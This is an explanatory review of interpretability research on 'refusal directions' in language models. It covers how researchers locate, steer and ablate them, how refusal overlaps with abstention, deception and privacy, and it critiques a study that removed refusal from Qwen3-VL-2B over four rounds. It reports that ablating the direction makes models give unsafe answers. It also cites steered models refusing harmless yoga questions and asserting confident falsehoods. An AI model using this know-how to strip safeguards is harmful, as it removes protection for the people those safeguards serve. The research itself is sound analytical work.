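# Is refusal in language models entangled with deception, privacy and uncertainty?

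## What a refusal direction is and how it is found

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train models to do this mainly so that they will not help people do harm, and the refusal is usually a short stock reply such as "I can't help with that". A model may use similar words when it does not know the answer. For example, a model asked for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door may reply that it can't provide one, while a careful model asked who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist, will reply that it can't say. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses both prompts as examples.

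*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ by only a few words but call for refusal for different reasons. In one pair, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which does not exist, and the phone number of a named person in the user's apartment building, which is private. Each pair comes with two harmless variants, such as a question about the phone number of the Library of Congress. In 213 of 269 such sets, all six models tested declined both problem questions and answered both harmless ones.

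Researchers can trace much of a model's refusal behaviour to one direction in its activations. They don't yet know whether that direction also represents deception, privacy and uncertainty, or how removing refusal changes any overlap and the model's other behaviour. People already intervene on refusal, either to reduce needless refusals or to remove safeguards. If refusal and uncertainty partly share a representation, both kinds of intervention may also change when the model says it doesn't know something.

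### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024). The list starts as fixed values that the model looks up for that token, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, brings in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result of its computation back to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every part of the model reads from and updates. An activation is the value of the list at one layer and one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, and it repeats this process to generate a reply one token at a time.

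A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where distances and directions are calculated in the same way. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in such a space, and that an activation lies further along a concept's direction when the concept is more strongly present.

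Chat software wraps each user message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. By the time the model reaches those tokens, it has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

### Difference in means

The standard recipe for a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. Do the same with harmless prompts. Average each set and subtract:

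*r* = (average of *h* over harmful prompts) − (average of *h* over harmless prompts)

Here *h* is an activation and *r* is the refusal direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (6, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Then *r* = (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3).

Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. The subtraction gives a different result at every layer and template token, so they had many candidate directions. They chose one that switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) still follows this method.

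The method's weakness is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of prompts, including unwanted ones. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from collections built for safety testing and their harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, and such sources differ in subject and phrasing as well as in harm. A refusal direction may therefore mix harm with these other differences. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an online study of the open model OLMo, warns that directions of this kind can reflect wording or sentence structure instead of meaning. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) also used harmless prompts that differed in form from the harmful ones, so it describes its direction as a contrast between harmful and benign prompts that is linked to refusal, rather than as a pure measure of harm.

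Itai and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using templates. Their harmful and harmless prompts share the sentence "Write a tutorial on how to…" and differ only in the task, such as picking a lock or drafting a weekly meal plan. In the small open model Qwen3-4B, directions from these matched pairs changed behaviour more than directions from separately gathered prompts did. That fits the idea that the usual direction includes some features unrelated to refusal. However, the comparison favours the matched pairs, since the test prompts came from the same templates.

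### Steering and ablation

With a direction in hand, a researcher can interfere with the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If *h* = (5, 10) and *r* = (4, 3), the activation becomes (9, 13) with α = 1 and (1, 7) with α = −1.

Ablation removes from the activation whatever lies along the direction, no more and no less:

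*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, *h*·*r* = 5×4 + 10×3 = 50 and *r*·*r* = 16 + 9 = 25, so the part of *h* along *r* is (50/25)*r* = 2*r* = (8, 6). Subtracting this from *h* leaves (−3, 4), which has no part along *r* because −3×4 + 4×3 = 0.

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, even one that has no component along the refusal direction. For example, steering with α = −1 moves an activation at (−3, 4), which has no such component, to (−7, 1), while ablation leaves it unchanged.

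Both interventions test whether the direction affects the model's reply. A difference between harmful and harmless prompts along some direction is only a correlation, and the model might not use it. If changing the activation along that direction changes the reply, that is much stronger evidence that the model uses it.

### Comparing directions and taking them apart

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

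cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For (4, 3) and (3, 4) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (4, 3) and (−3, 4) it is 0. Unlike in two dimensions, almost any two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore low, but still several times larger than expected by chance.

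Difference in means works only when somebody has named the contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a separate network that learns a large stock of directions, often many thousands, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The training penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the weights *f* are zero for any one token. The term *b* is a constant offset. Each learned direction *d* is a feature. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "apology". These names can be wrong or too narrow. Arditi and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders only in passing, as a way of discovering directions without supervision, but the method also offers a second way to study a refusal direction, by checking which features it overlaps with.

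### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, all now several generations old, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the refusal direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models start refusing. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

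This was strong evidence that a single direction affects whether a model refuses. It was much weaker evidence about what the direction represents, as the researchers acknowledged. They wrote that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

Their scoring method adds to the doubt because it cannot distinguish refusal from inability. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a dozen stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "I'm unable to". A model that said it was unable to name the author of an invented novel would therefore count as refusing. This hardly matters with harmful test prompts, but the quicker measure that helped select the direction has the same limitation. It used the probability of the reply's first token, which for the Gemma models was "I". The selection therefore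 favoured a direction that influences how replies begin, and refusals and statements of inability begin in the same way.

Arditi and colleagues knew that counting refusal phrases was a crude measure and added a second score from a model trained to detect harmful content. The two scores sometimes disagreed. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a Llama 3 model without its refusal direction explained that there is none. That answer contained no refusal phrase, but it wasn't harmful either.

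### Recognising harm and refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could reflect the harm in the prompt or the refusal that follows it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they resembled those for other accepted requests. So the activations mainly reflected harm at the earlier position and whether the model would refuse at the later one.

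Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by taking the difference in means at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so they needed another test to show that the two have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

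That is good evidence for two directions, but the effect of the second is less clear. Asked whether a request to make a bomb is harmful, the unsteered model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The direction may be making negative words more probable whatever the question, which is a likelier explanation than the model now judging the request harmless. A reader of the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a similar objection, arguing that a true refusal would decline to answer the question at all. The researchers agreed that the effect may be "more shallow" than a decision to decline, and that the direction may just elicit the tokens that models learn to use when refusing. The 2024 yoga reply does not fit this explanation well, because adding the direction there also led the model to claim danger.

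Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, found a similar division by another method and called the two parts a recognition axis and an execution axis. In early layers the axes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers the cosine rises to near 0, roughly what random directions would give. The paper presents this separation as universal, but its behavioural results are more mixed. When the researchers pushed ambiguous prompts along the recognition axis, Llama 3.1 read many of them as sinister but refused fewer than one in ten of those, mostly writing the darker text with a warning attached. Mistral and Qwen2.5 refused more than 93% of the prompts they read that way, so in those two models recognising harm still led to refusal even though the axes were nearly perpendicular.

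The separation may or may not be a flaw. *HARC* (2026) treats it as one and trains models to couple the two directions, to make them harder to suppress with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal.

### Safety refusal and abstention

None of this work on harm covers the invented novel. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides useful definitions for that case. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because answering would be unsafe or against policy, even if it could answer well. In an abstention, the model declines because it has no sound basis for an answer: the evidence is missing, the premise is false, the problem has no solution, or the model never learned the fact. More information can resolve an abstention but not a safety refusal.

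Terminology varies between papers. Son and colleagues call abstention "knowledge-based refusal". Itai and colleagues use "abstention" for every kind of non-answer, including safety refusals and responses to ambiguous questions. For example, a model asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out should first find out which film of that name is meant. Here, "abstention" has only the narrow meaning.

Lim and colleagues computed one direction for safety refusal and another for abstention, then steered models with each while asking who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra. When steered towards safety refusal, Llama 3.1 replied, "I can't provide information on that," and Gemma 3 replied that the question called for sexually suggestive content. When steered towards abstention, Llama 3.1 answered that there is no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 answered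 that it was a trick question because neither man had children.

The replies under abstention steering are confident false statements rather than admissions of ignorance. Under the phrase count used in 2024, Llama's first reply would register as a refusal but its second probably would not, though both omit Cleopatra's name.

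## Three things entanglement can mean

Steering Llama 3.1 towards safety refusal and steering it towards abstention both stopped it from naming Cleopatra. The two behaviours could still have little in common inside the model, since different causes can produce the same omission. When researchers call two behaviours entangled, they may mean any of three things, each with its own test:

- Overlap in direction: the directions for the two behaviours point partly the same way. Researchers test this by computing the cosine similarity, or by regressing one direction on several others.
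- Shared components: the same sparse autoencoder features are active in both behaviours. Researchers list the features for each and count the ones in common.
- Causal coupling: changing one behaviour changes the other. Researchers steer or ablate one and measure the other.

Two behaviours can be entangled in one of these senses and not in another.

### Overlap in direction

Suppose uncertainty has a direction *u* and refusal a direction *r*, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. In two dimensions, *u* could be (1, 0) and *r* could be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of length 5 along *u* is then *h* = (5, 0). Its dot product with *r* is 3, so ablating *r* subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4).

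The part along *u* has fallen from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%, or 0.6². The cosine counts twice because it determines both how much of *h* lies along *r* and how much of the subtracted piece lies along *u*. The whole activation still has length 4, since ablation also moved it to −2.4 on an axis where it had been at zero. For any cosine *c*, the share lost along *u* is *c*²:

| Cosine between *u* and *r* | Share lost along *u* | What remains of 5 |
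|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.95 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 4.80 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 3.20 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.55 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 1.80 |

The loss at a cosine of 0.1 is small in the table because the table only covers activations that lie entirely along *u*. An activation on a harmful prompt may also have a large component along *r*, and ablation removes all of it. The loss along *u* is then *c* times that component. If an activation measures 5 along *u* and 20 along *r*, ablation at a cosine of 0.1 removes 2 of the 5, or 40%.

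Another common measure can make overlap look larger than it is. Son and colleagues take the direction midway between their safety-refusal and abstention directions and report how much of each lies along it. For two directions of length 1 with cosine *c*, that amount is √((1 + *c*)/2), so it adds no information to the cosine. Two perpendicular directions, whose cosine is 0, score 0.71.

Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three concepts, which can all be perpendicular to each other in three dimensions but not in two. In two dimensions, changing one concept must therefore affect another.

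### Shared components

A cosine reduces the comparison to one number, while sparse autoencoder features show which parts two behaviours share. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, made the feature comparison across 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. For each category, they scored every feature by how often it was active on prompts the model rightly refused, minus how often it was active on harmless prompts the model answered. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.7. They then checked which high-scoring features recurred across categories.

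This test and the cosine can give different results. Let *a* and *b* be two perpendicular features of length 1. Suppose safety refusal raises both, so its direction is *a* + *b*, while abstention raises *a* and lowers *b*, so its direction is *a* − *b*. Both behaviours raise *a*, but the cosine between their directions is 0 because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0.

A count of shared components should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods that each select the 1% of a model's components most responsible for refusal. The overlap, meaning the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either, was 3–6%. Two random selections of 1% would overlap by about 0.5%, so the measured overlap is small but 6–12 times what chance would produce. Either selection was enough to make the model refuse, so two mostly different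 sets of components can produce the same behaviour.

Conversely, a component can be present without having much effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions about events after its training data ends. The direction for these replies breaks down into seven features, including ones for hedging, polite wording and apology. Only one of the seven, which writes the opening word "As", accounts for the direction's causal effect. If safety refusals shared only the politeness feature with these replies, removing that feature might stop neither behaviour.

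### Causal coupling

Behaviours can also affect each other when their directions don't overlap. Suppose a model's refusal and uncertainty signals are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions, which have a cosine of 0. A later layer adds the two signals, and the model declines when the total exceeds 5. A harmful prompt gives 4 of refusal and 2 of uncertainty, so the total is 6 and the model declines. Subtracting 2 along the uncertainty direction lowers the total to 4, so the model answers even though the refusal signal hasn't changed.

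The example is artificial, but thresholds are a common way to model refusal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) uses a threshold with a single refusal signal.

Under the same rule, an intervention on refusal can make the model less honest. Suppose a question about an invented novel produces a refusal signal of 1 and an uncertainty signal of 4.5, and the model declines to answer. Ablating the refusal direction leaves only 4.5, which is too little to make the model decline, so it makes up an author. Coupling can also be one-way. If a prompt produces a refusal signal of 6 and an uncertainty signal of 1, the model still refuses when the uncertainty signal is removed, but not when the refusal signal is removed.

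A cosine can't capture this difference because it is symmetric. That may be partly why it predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour changed others.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention. They began with the usual difference-in-means direction, *v*. They then searched for a second direction, *r*, that also controlled refusal but was exactly perpendicular to *v*. With *v* scaled to length 1, ablating it cannot change the component along *r* at the same layer:

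*r*·(*h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*) = *r*·*h* − (*v*·*h*)(*r*·*v*) = *r*·*h*

The researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through the small open model Gemma 2 2B, ablated one direction and tracked the other through the layers. Whichever direction they ablated, the other was also weaker in later layers. The layers in between transform the activation, so an early change along one direction can become a later change along another.

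They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other at any layer considered. They penalised such changes during the search and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Ablating more of these together reduced refusal further, which they took as evidence that the directions belong to different mechanisms.

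Even this standard doesn't rule out coupled behaviour. In the threshold example, removing uncertainty leaves the refusal signal at 4 but changes the reply. A test that only measures how strongly the model represents each signal would miss this. Wollschläger and colleagues left the last tenth of the layers out of their penalty because applying it there restricted the model's output too much, so signals that stay separate until then could still combine in those layers. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two nearly perpendicular refusal directions for different kinds of harm, but leaves open whether they have different causes.

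There is still a case for taking perpendicularity seriously. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that changing one feature causes little unintended distortion if the features are almost perpendicular, in a simplified setting where activations are weighted sums of features. But the theorem is about whether an intervention changes only the intended feature, and later layers may still use that feature for several behaviours.

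Different components can also be coupled because one affects the other. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing harm features also suppressed separate refusal features downstream and made refusal less likely.

Some researchers use the word "entanglement" only for causal effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steer one behaviour and record how much the score changes on every test of other behaviours. They square the changes, average them and take the square root. Changes of +3 and −4 points give √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. Squaring discards the sign, so a model that becomes more truthful gets the same value as one that becomes less truthful by the same amount. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to explain why the side effects occur.

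Interventions can also suggest a connection that isn't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. They then define a direction halfway between that neuron's axis and the axis that controls the verb. The neuron makes sentences about men and women differ along this direction, so copying the value from one sentence to another also shifts the verb axis and can change "is" to "are". The test therefore wrongly suggests that gender determines the verb.

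Sutter and colleagues also found such mixtures in real models, in tasks on grammar and two-digit addition. They used a more flexible search than difference in means, but the same risk applies here. A supposed uncertainty direction might combine a part that separates known facts from unknown ones but has no effect on the model's output, and a part that triggers refusal but is unrelated to uncertainty. Steering with each part separately would help show whether this is the case.

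### How prompts can create overlap

Difference in means can also make directions overlap when the underlying concepts don't. Suppose each activation has three numbers, representing harm, commands and uncertainty. If the harmful prompts are all commands and the harmless ones are all questions, the refusal direction might be (4, 3, 0), where the 3 reflects grammar. An uncertainty direction computed from unanswerable commands ("Name the author of *Starlight Reverie*") and answerable questions might be (0, 3, 4). The cosine between the two directions is 9/25, or 0.36, entirely because both datasets contrast commands with questions.

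Ablating this refusal direction would also affect harmless commands. For example, a harmless command at (0, 3, 0) would move to (−1.44, 1.92, 0) and lose 36% of its command signal. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) lists imperative grammar among the unwanted parts of a refusal direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the type of prompt changes the direction of the resulting steering vector.

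Matched prompts, such as Son and colleagues' sets of four, reduce this problem but don't remove differences that come from the reply, which can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never recognised a contradiction. They built a steering vector from the difference between successful and failed attempts, and applying it only to the contradictions corrected every answer. But on problems the model already handled well, the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. The vector had mostly captured a preference for the answer "contradiction" rather than better reasoning.

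Refusal directions can have the same problem. In a matched pair, one prompt leads to a refusal and the other to an answer, so the difference between their activations includes whatever prepares the model to write "I can't". A direction for abstention may include the same preparation. The two directions could then have a high cosine similarity because the replies begin alike, even if the model represents the reasons for declining separately. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the answers across the two groups, or removing the directions that directly raise the probability of particular words.

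### Regression on concept vectors

Regression compares a refusal direction with several concept vectors at once. It looks for the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the refusal direction:

*r* ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Each *a* is a concept vector, such as one for deception or privacy, and each *w* is its coefficient. The explained variance, *R*², is the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the sum accounts for. It is 1 if the sum reproduces the direction exactly and 0 if the direction is perpendicular to every concept vector. With one concept vector, *R*² is its squared cosine with the refusal direction. Cristofano uses this approach to track a refusal direction through repeated rounds of removal.

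The coefficients are harder to interpret than *R*² because they depend on the lengths of the concept vectors. For example, if *r* = (4, 3), the best coefficient is 2 for *a* = (2, 0) and 4 for *a* = (1, 0), although both concept vectors have the same direction and give an *R*² of 0.64. Concept vectors computed as raw differences in means have different lengths, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean that the concept makes up more of the refusal direction.

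When concept vectors are correlated, a concept can also have a high cosine with the refusal direction but a zero or negative coefficient. Suppose the privacy vector is (1, 0), the deception vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the refusal direction is again (4, 3). The refusal direction is five times the deception vector, so the coefficients are 5 for deception and 0 for privacy, even though the cosine between refusal and privacy is 0.8. If the refusal direction were (3, 3) instead, the privacy coefficient would be −1, despite a cosine of 0.71. A coefficient therefore measures what a concept adds once the others are in the sum, and it can change when someone adds or drops another concept.

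Cristofano uses ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients. The penalty makes results less erratic when concept vectors are correlated, but it gives the vectors' lengths even more influence. For a single vector, the coefficient becomes (*r*·*a*)/(*a*·*a* + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4 and *r* = (4, 3), the vector (2, 0) now explains 48% of the refusal direction and the vector (1, 0) explains 23%, although they point the same way.

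Even a meaningless vector will have an *R*² above zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors as controls because they are nearly perpendicular to the direction under study, but they still overlap slightly with each concept vector. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, and each averages 1/*d* because no axis is special. If none of the *K* concept vectors is a weighted sum of the others, they span *K* dimensions. Regression without a penalty recovers the part of the random vector within those dimensions, so *R*² averages *K*/*d*. With ten concept vectors, that average would be about 0.5% in 2,048 dimensions and about 0.24% in 4,096.

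That baseline is probably too low for real refusal directions. Differences between activations don't spread evenly over every dimension, and Ong and colleagues apply a correction because steering directions tend to point broadly the same way. If the differences were spread evenly over only 200 dimensions, ten unrelated concept vectors would explain about 5% by chance. A fairer comparison would replace the random vector with differences in means between ordinary sets of prompts unrelated to refusal.

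## One refusal direction taken apart in four rounds

In January 2026 Cristofano, an independent researcher, used regression on concept vectors to measure the deception, privacy and uncertainty components of the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that accepts text and images. Cristofano repeated the analysis after each round of removing refusal from the model. Deception was the largest component at first, but by the third round uncertainty was larger. Cristofano concluded that the model had moved from "I cannot allow this" to "I do not know this".

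If that is right, refusal consists of several ways of declining, and removing one exposes another. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a few sentences and a graph in a paper whose main claim is that refusal can be removed with little damage to a model's other abilities.

### The procedure and the numbers

Cristofano computed the refusal direction as the difference in means between about 112 harmful prompts and a matching harmless set. Each concept vector came from two smaller sets, typically with 10 to 15 prompts apiece. Deception, privacy and epistemic uncertainty (not knowing) were "targets", concepts that Cristofano considered relevant to refusal. Other vectors represented abilities to protect, such as logic, mathematics, coding and curiosity, or features of style, such as sentiment, agreement and the grammar of negative commands.

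In each round, Cristofano recomputed all these directions, removed the part of the refusal direction that the ability and style vectors could predict, and edited the model to suppress the rest. The next round's harmful set contained only the prompts that the edited model still refused. The original model refused 83.3% of the harmful test prompts, and the final one refused none.

The paper reports these figures for one late layer:

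| Round | Deception | Privacy | Uncertainty | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.42 | 2.95 | not given | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.40 | not given | 2.01 | not given |
| 4 | not given | not given | not given | 0.4% |

Cristofano proposes that refusal in round 1 "primarily manifests as simulating policy constraints", meaning the model behaves as if a rule prevented it from answering. By round 3 the deception component has collapsed, and Cristofano interprets the refusal as the model declining as if it lacked the knowledge. In round 4 the concepts explain almost nothing, which Cristofano describes as refusal structure dissolving.

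This interpretation depends on five premises:

1. The concept vectors measure what their names say.
2. The coefficients are comparable across concepts and rounds.
3. The shift happened in the model and not just in the set of prompts.
4. One layer of one small model is typical of others.
5. The model's replies changed in kind.

### What the concept vectors contain

The January paper doesn't print its concept prompts. A sequel from later that month, *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), describes a larger collection of 20 concepts with 50 prompts on each side. The original prompts may have differed, but the sequel is the best available guide to what the concept names mean.

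The deception vector in the sequel comes from contrasting harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, with harmless instructions, such as one to verify the sources of some information. The refusal direction comes from nearly the same contrast. If the first paper used similar prompts, a large deception coefficient may show only that one set of harmful requests resembles another. Such a vector also represents users asking for help to deceive other people, rather than the model deceiving the user, which a simulated policy constraint would involve.

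The privacy vector has a similar problem. Its examples contrast sentences like "My home address is 123 Maple Street" with sentences like "The capital of France is Paris." In the first, someone discloses their own address, whereas a privacy refusal usually responds to a request for another person's details. The two sentences also differ in grammatical person.

The uncertainty vector's name describes it more accurately, since the vector contrasts unanswerable or nonsensical questions with answerable ones. But a nonsensical question is different from a sensible one whose answer the model never learned. And if the model declines the unanswerable questions, the vector may also include a signal that the model is about to write "I can't".

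Another weakness is that Cristofano used only 10 to 15 prompts a side. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested how many examples a difference-in-means vector needs before it stabilizes, by comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs on 36 datasets and a Llama 2 model. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. With as few prompts as Cristofano used, another writer's prompts for the same concept could have produced a noticeably different vector.

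### What the coefficients compare

The concept vectors in the January paper are raw differences, not scaled to a common length as they are in the sequel. Deception's larger coefficient (6.42, compared with 2.95 for privacy) therefore doesn't show that deception makes up more of the refusal direction.

Comparing one concept across rounds may not avoid this problem, because Cristofano recomputed the concept vectors after each edit. The deception vector in round 3 may differ in length and direction from the one in round 1. Raw lengths can vary even between related models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that concept directions in Qwen3 models of different sizes ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of a typical activation, with no clear relationship to model size.

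The refusal direction may also have become shorter. Suppressing it tends to bring harmful and harmless prompts closer together, and halving the difference between them halves every coefficient. Some of the fall in the deception coefficient from 6.42 to 0.40 may therefore reflect a weaker refusal signal overall.

A shorter refusal direction can't explain why uncertainty overtook deception, because it would shrink both coefficients by the same factor. The paper gives no uncertainty coefficient for round 1, but it describes deception and privacy as dominant, so uncertainty's was probably below 2.95. The deception coefficient would then have been more than twice the uncertainty coefficient in round 1, and only a fifth of it in round 3. That would be a substantial change in the mixture if the concept vectors were stable.

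Even so, uncertainty may not have grown. It could have risen to 2.01 from near zero or fallen to 2.01 from 2.9, and the paper's statement that uncertainty "remains dominant" in round 3 doesn't show which happened. If it fell, the edits weakened both components, but deception weakened faster.

It is also unclear what the coefficients are. The only regression the January paper defines uses the ability and style vectors, so the coefficients for deception, privacy and uncertainty must come from another calculation. They could be weights from a regression on all the concepts, or projections, which compare the refusal direction with each concept separately. When concepts are correlated, the two methods can give very different results.

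### How much of the direction the concepts explain

Explained variance avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the length of the refusal direction. In an ordinary regression it equals the squared cosine between the refusal direction and the closest possible mix of the concepts. For round 1:

cos = √0.035 ≈ 0.19

This corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so even the best mix would be closer to perpendicular than parallel to the refusal direction. By round 4, the cosine would be √0.004, or about 0.06.

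The squared coefficients in round 1 are 41.2 for deception and 8.7 for privacy. If the two vectors have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and account for the entire fit, deception would explain about 2.9% of the refusal direction and privacy about 0.6%. The other 96.5% would lie outside the named concepts. Cristofano's description of the direction as "dominated" by deception can apply only to the small part that the concepts explain.

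The deception part may still matter, since a small component can have a large effect on behaviour. But a regression can't identify such a component, and Cristofano didn't report steering with that part alone.

Some of the fit could be due to chance. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a study of search across text and images, lists the width of Qwen3-VL-2B as 2,048. The January paper doesn't state how many concepts it used, but it names ten as examples. With ten concepts and that width, chance would explain about 0.5% on average (standard deviation about 0.2 percentage points). The 3.5% in round 1 is well above that, while the 0.4% in round 4 is about what chance would give.

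With the sequel's 20 concepts, the chance figure would be 1.0% and the conclusion would not change. If the fit used only the three targets, the chance figure would be about 0.15%, and round 4 would be slightly above that.

However, random vectors are an easy standard to beat. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the cosines between vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that space would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The measured value was 0.281, about 20 times as large. On average, one concept vector therefore explained about 8% of another, more than twice as much as all of Cristofano's concepts explained together.

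The Gemma figure shows that real activation differences can overlap far more than random directions do. A set of concepts unrelated to refusal, such as weather and cooking, might also have explained 3.5% of Cristofano's direction. The Gemma figure isn't a baseline for Qwen, though, because it comes from a different model, each vector used only one prompt for its concept, and some of the concepts were related.

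The January paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It reports a cosine of about −0.22 between the model's refusal direction and the logic vector, so logic alone would explain about 4.8% (0.22²) of the refusal direction. But the paper reports only 3.5% for the fit with all the concepts, and adding concepts to an ordinary regression can't make the fit worse.

This could be because the penalty in Cristofano's ridge regression reduced the fit, the logic cosine comes from another layer, the fit left logic out, or the paper defines explained variance differently. If the penalty is responsible, the closest mix of concepts has a cosine above 0.19, so 0.19 is an upper limit only if the 3.5% comes from an unpenalised fit.

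### A change in the model or in the prompts

Each round changes the model and narrows the set of harmful prompts to those the model still refuses. Either change could rotate the refusal direction.

Suppose the original set has 80 requests for help with fraud and 20 requests that call for information the model lacks. On the fraud requests, the deception component averages 8 and the uncertainty component 0. On the others, deception averages 0 and uncertainty 2. The averages for the full set are:

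deception = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

uncertainty = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

Suppose the edit stops the model from refusing the fraud requests but doesn't change how it handles the other 20. The next direction comes only from those 20, so its deception component is 0 and its uncertainty component is 2. This closely resembles the reported shift from deception to uncertainty, even though the model still represents the remaining requests the same way and refuses them for the same reasons.

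The choice of prompts can make a large difference. The forum post *experiments on refusal shape in llms* computed one refusal direction from safety-related prompts and another from policy-related prompts. The cosine between them was only about 0.35, though using neighbouring layers rather than the same layer may have lowered it somewhat. Ablating the safety direction made the model accept harmful prompts from the safety set but not from the policy set. Under Cristofano's procedure, the policy prompts would have remained for the next round and pulled the new direction towards the policy direction.

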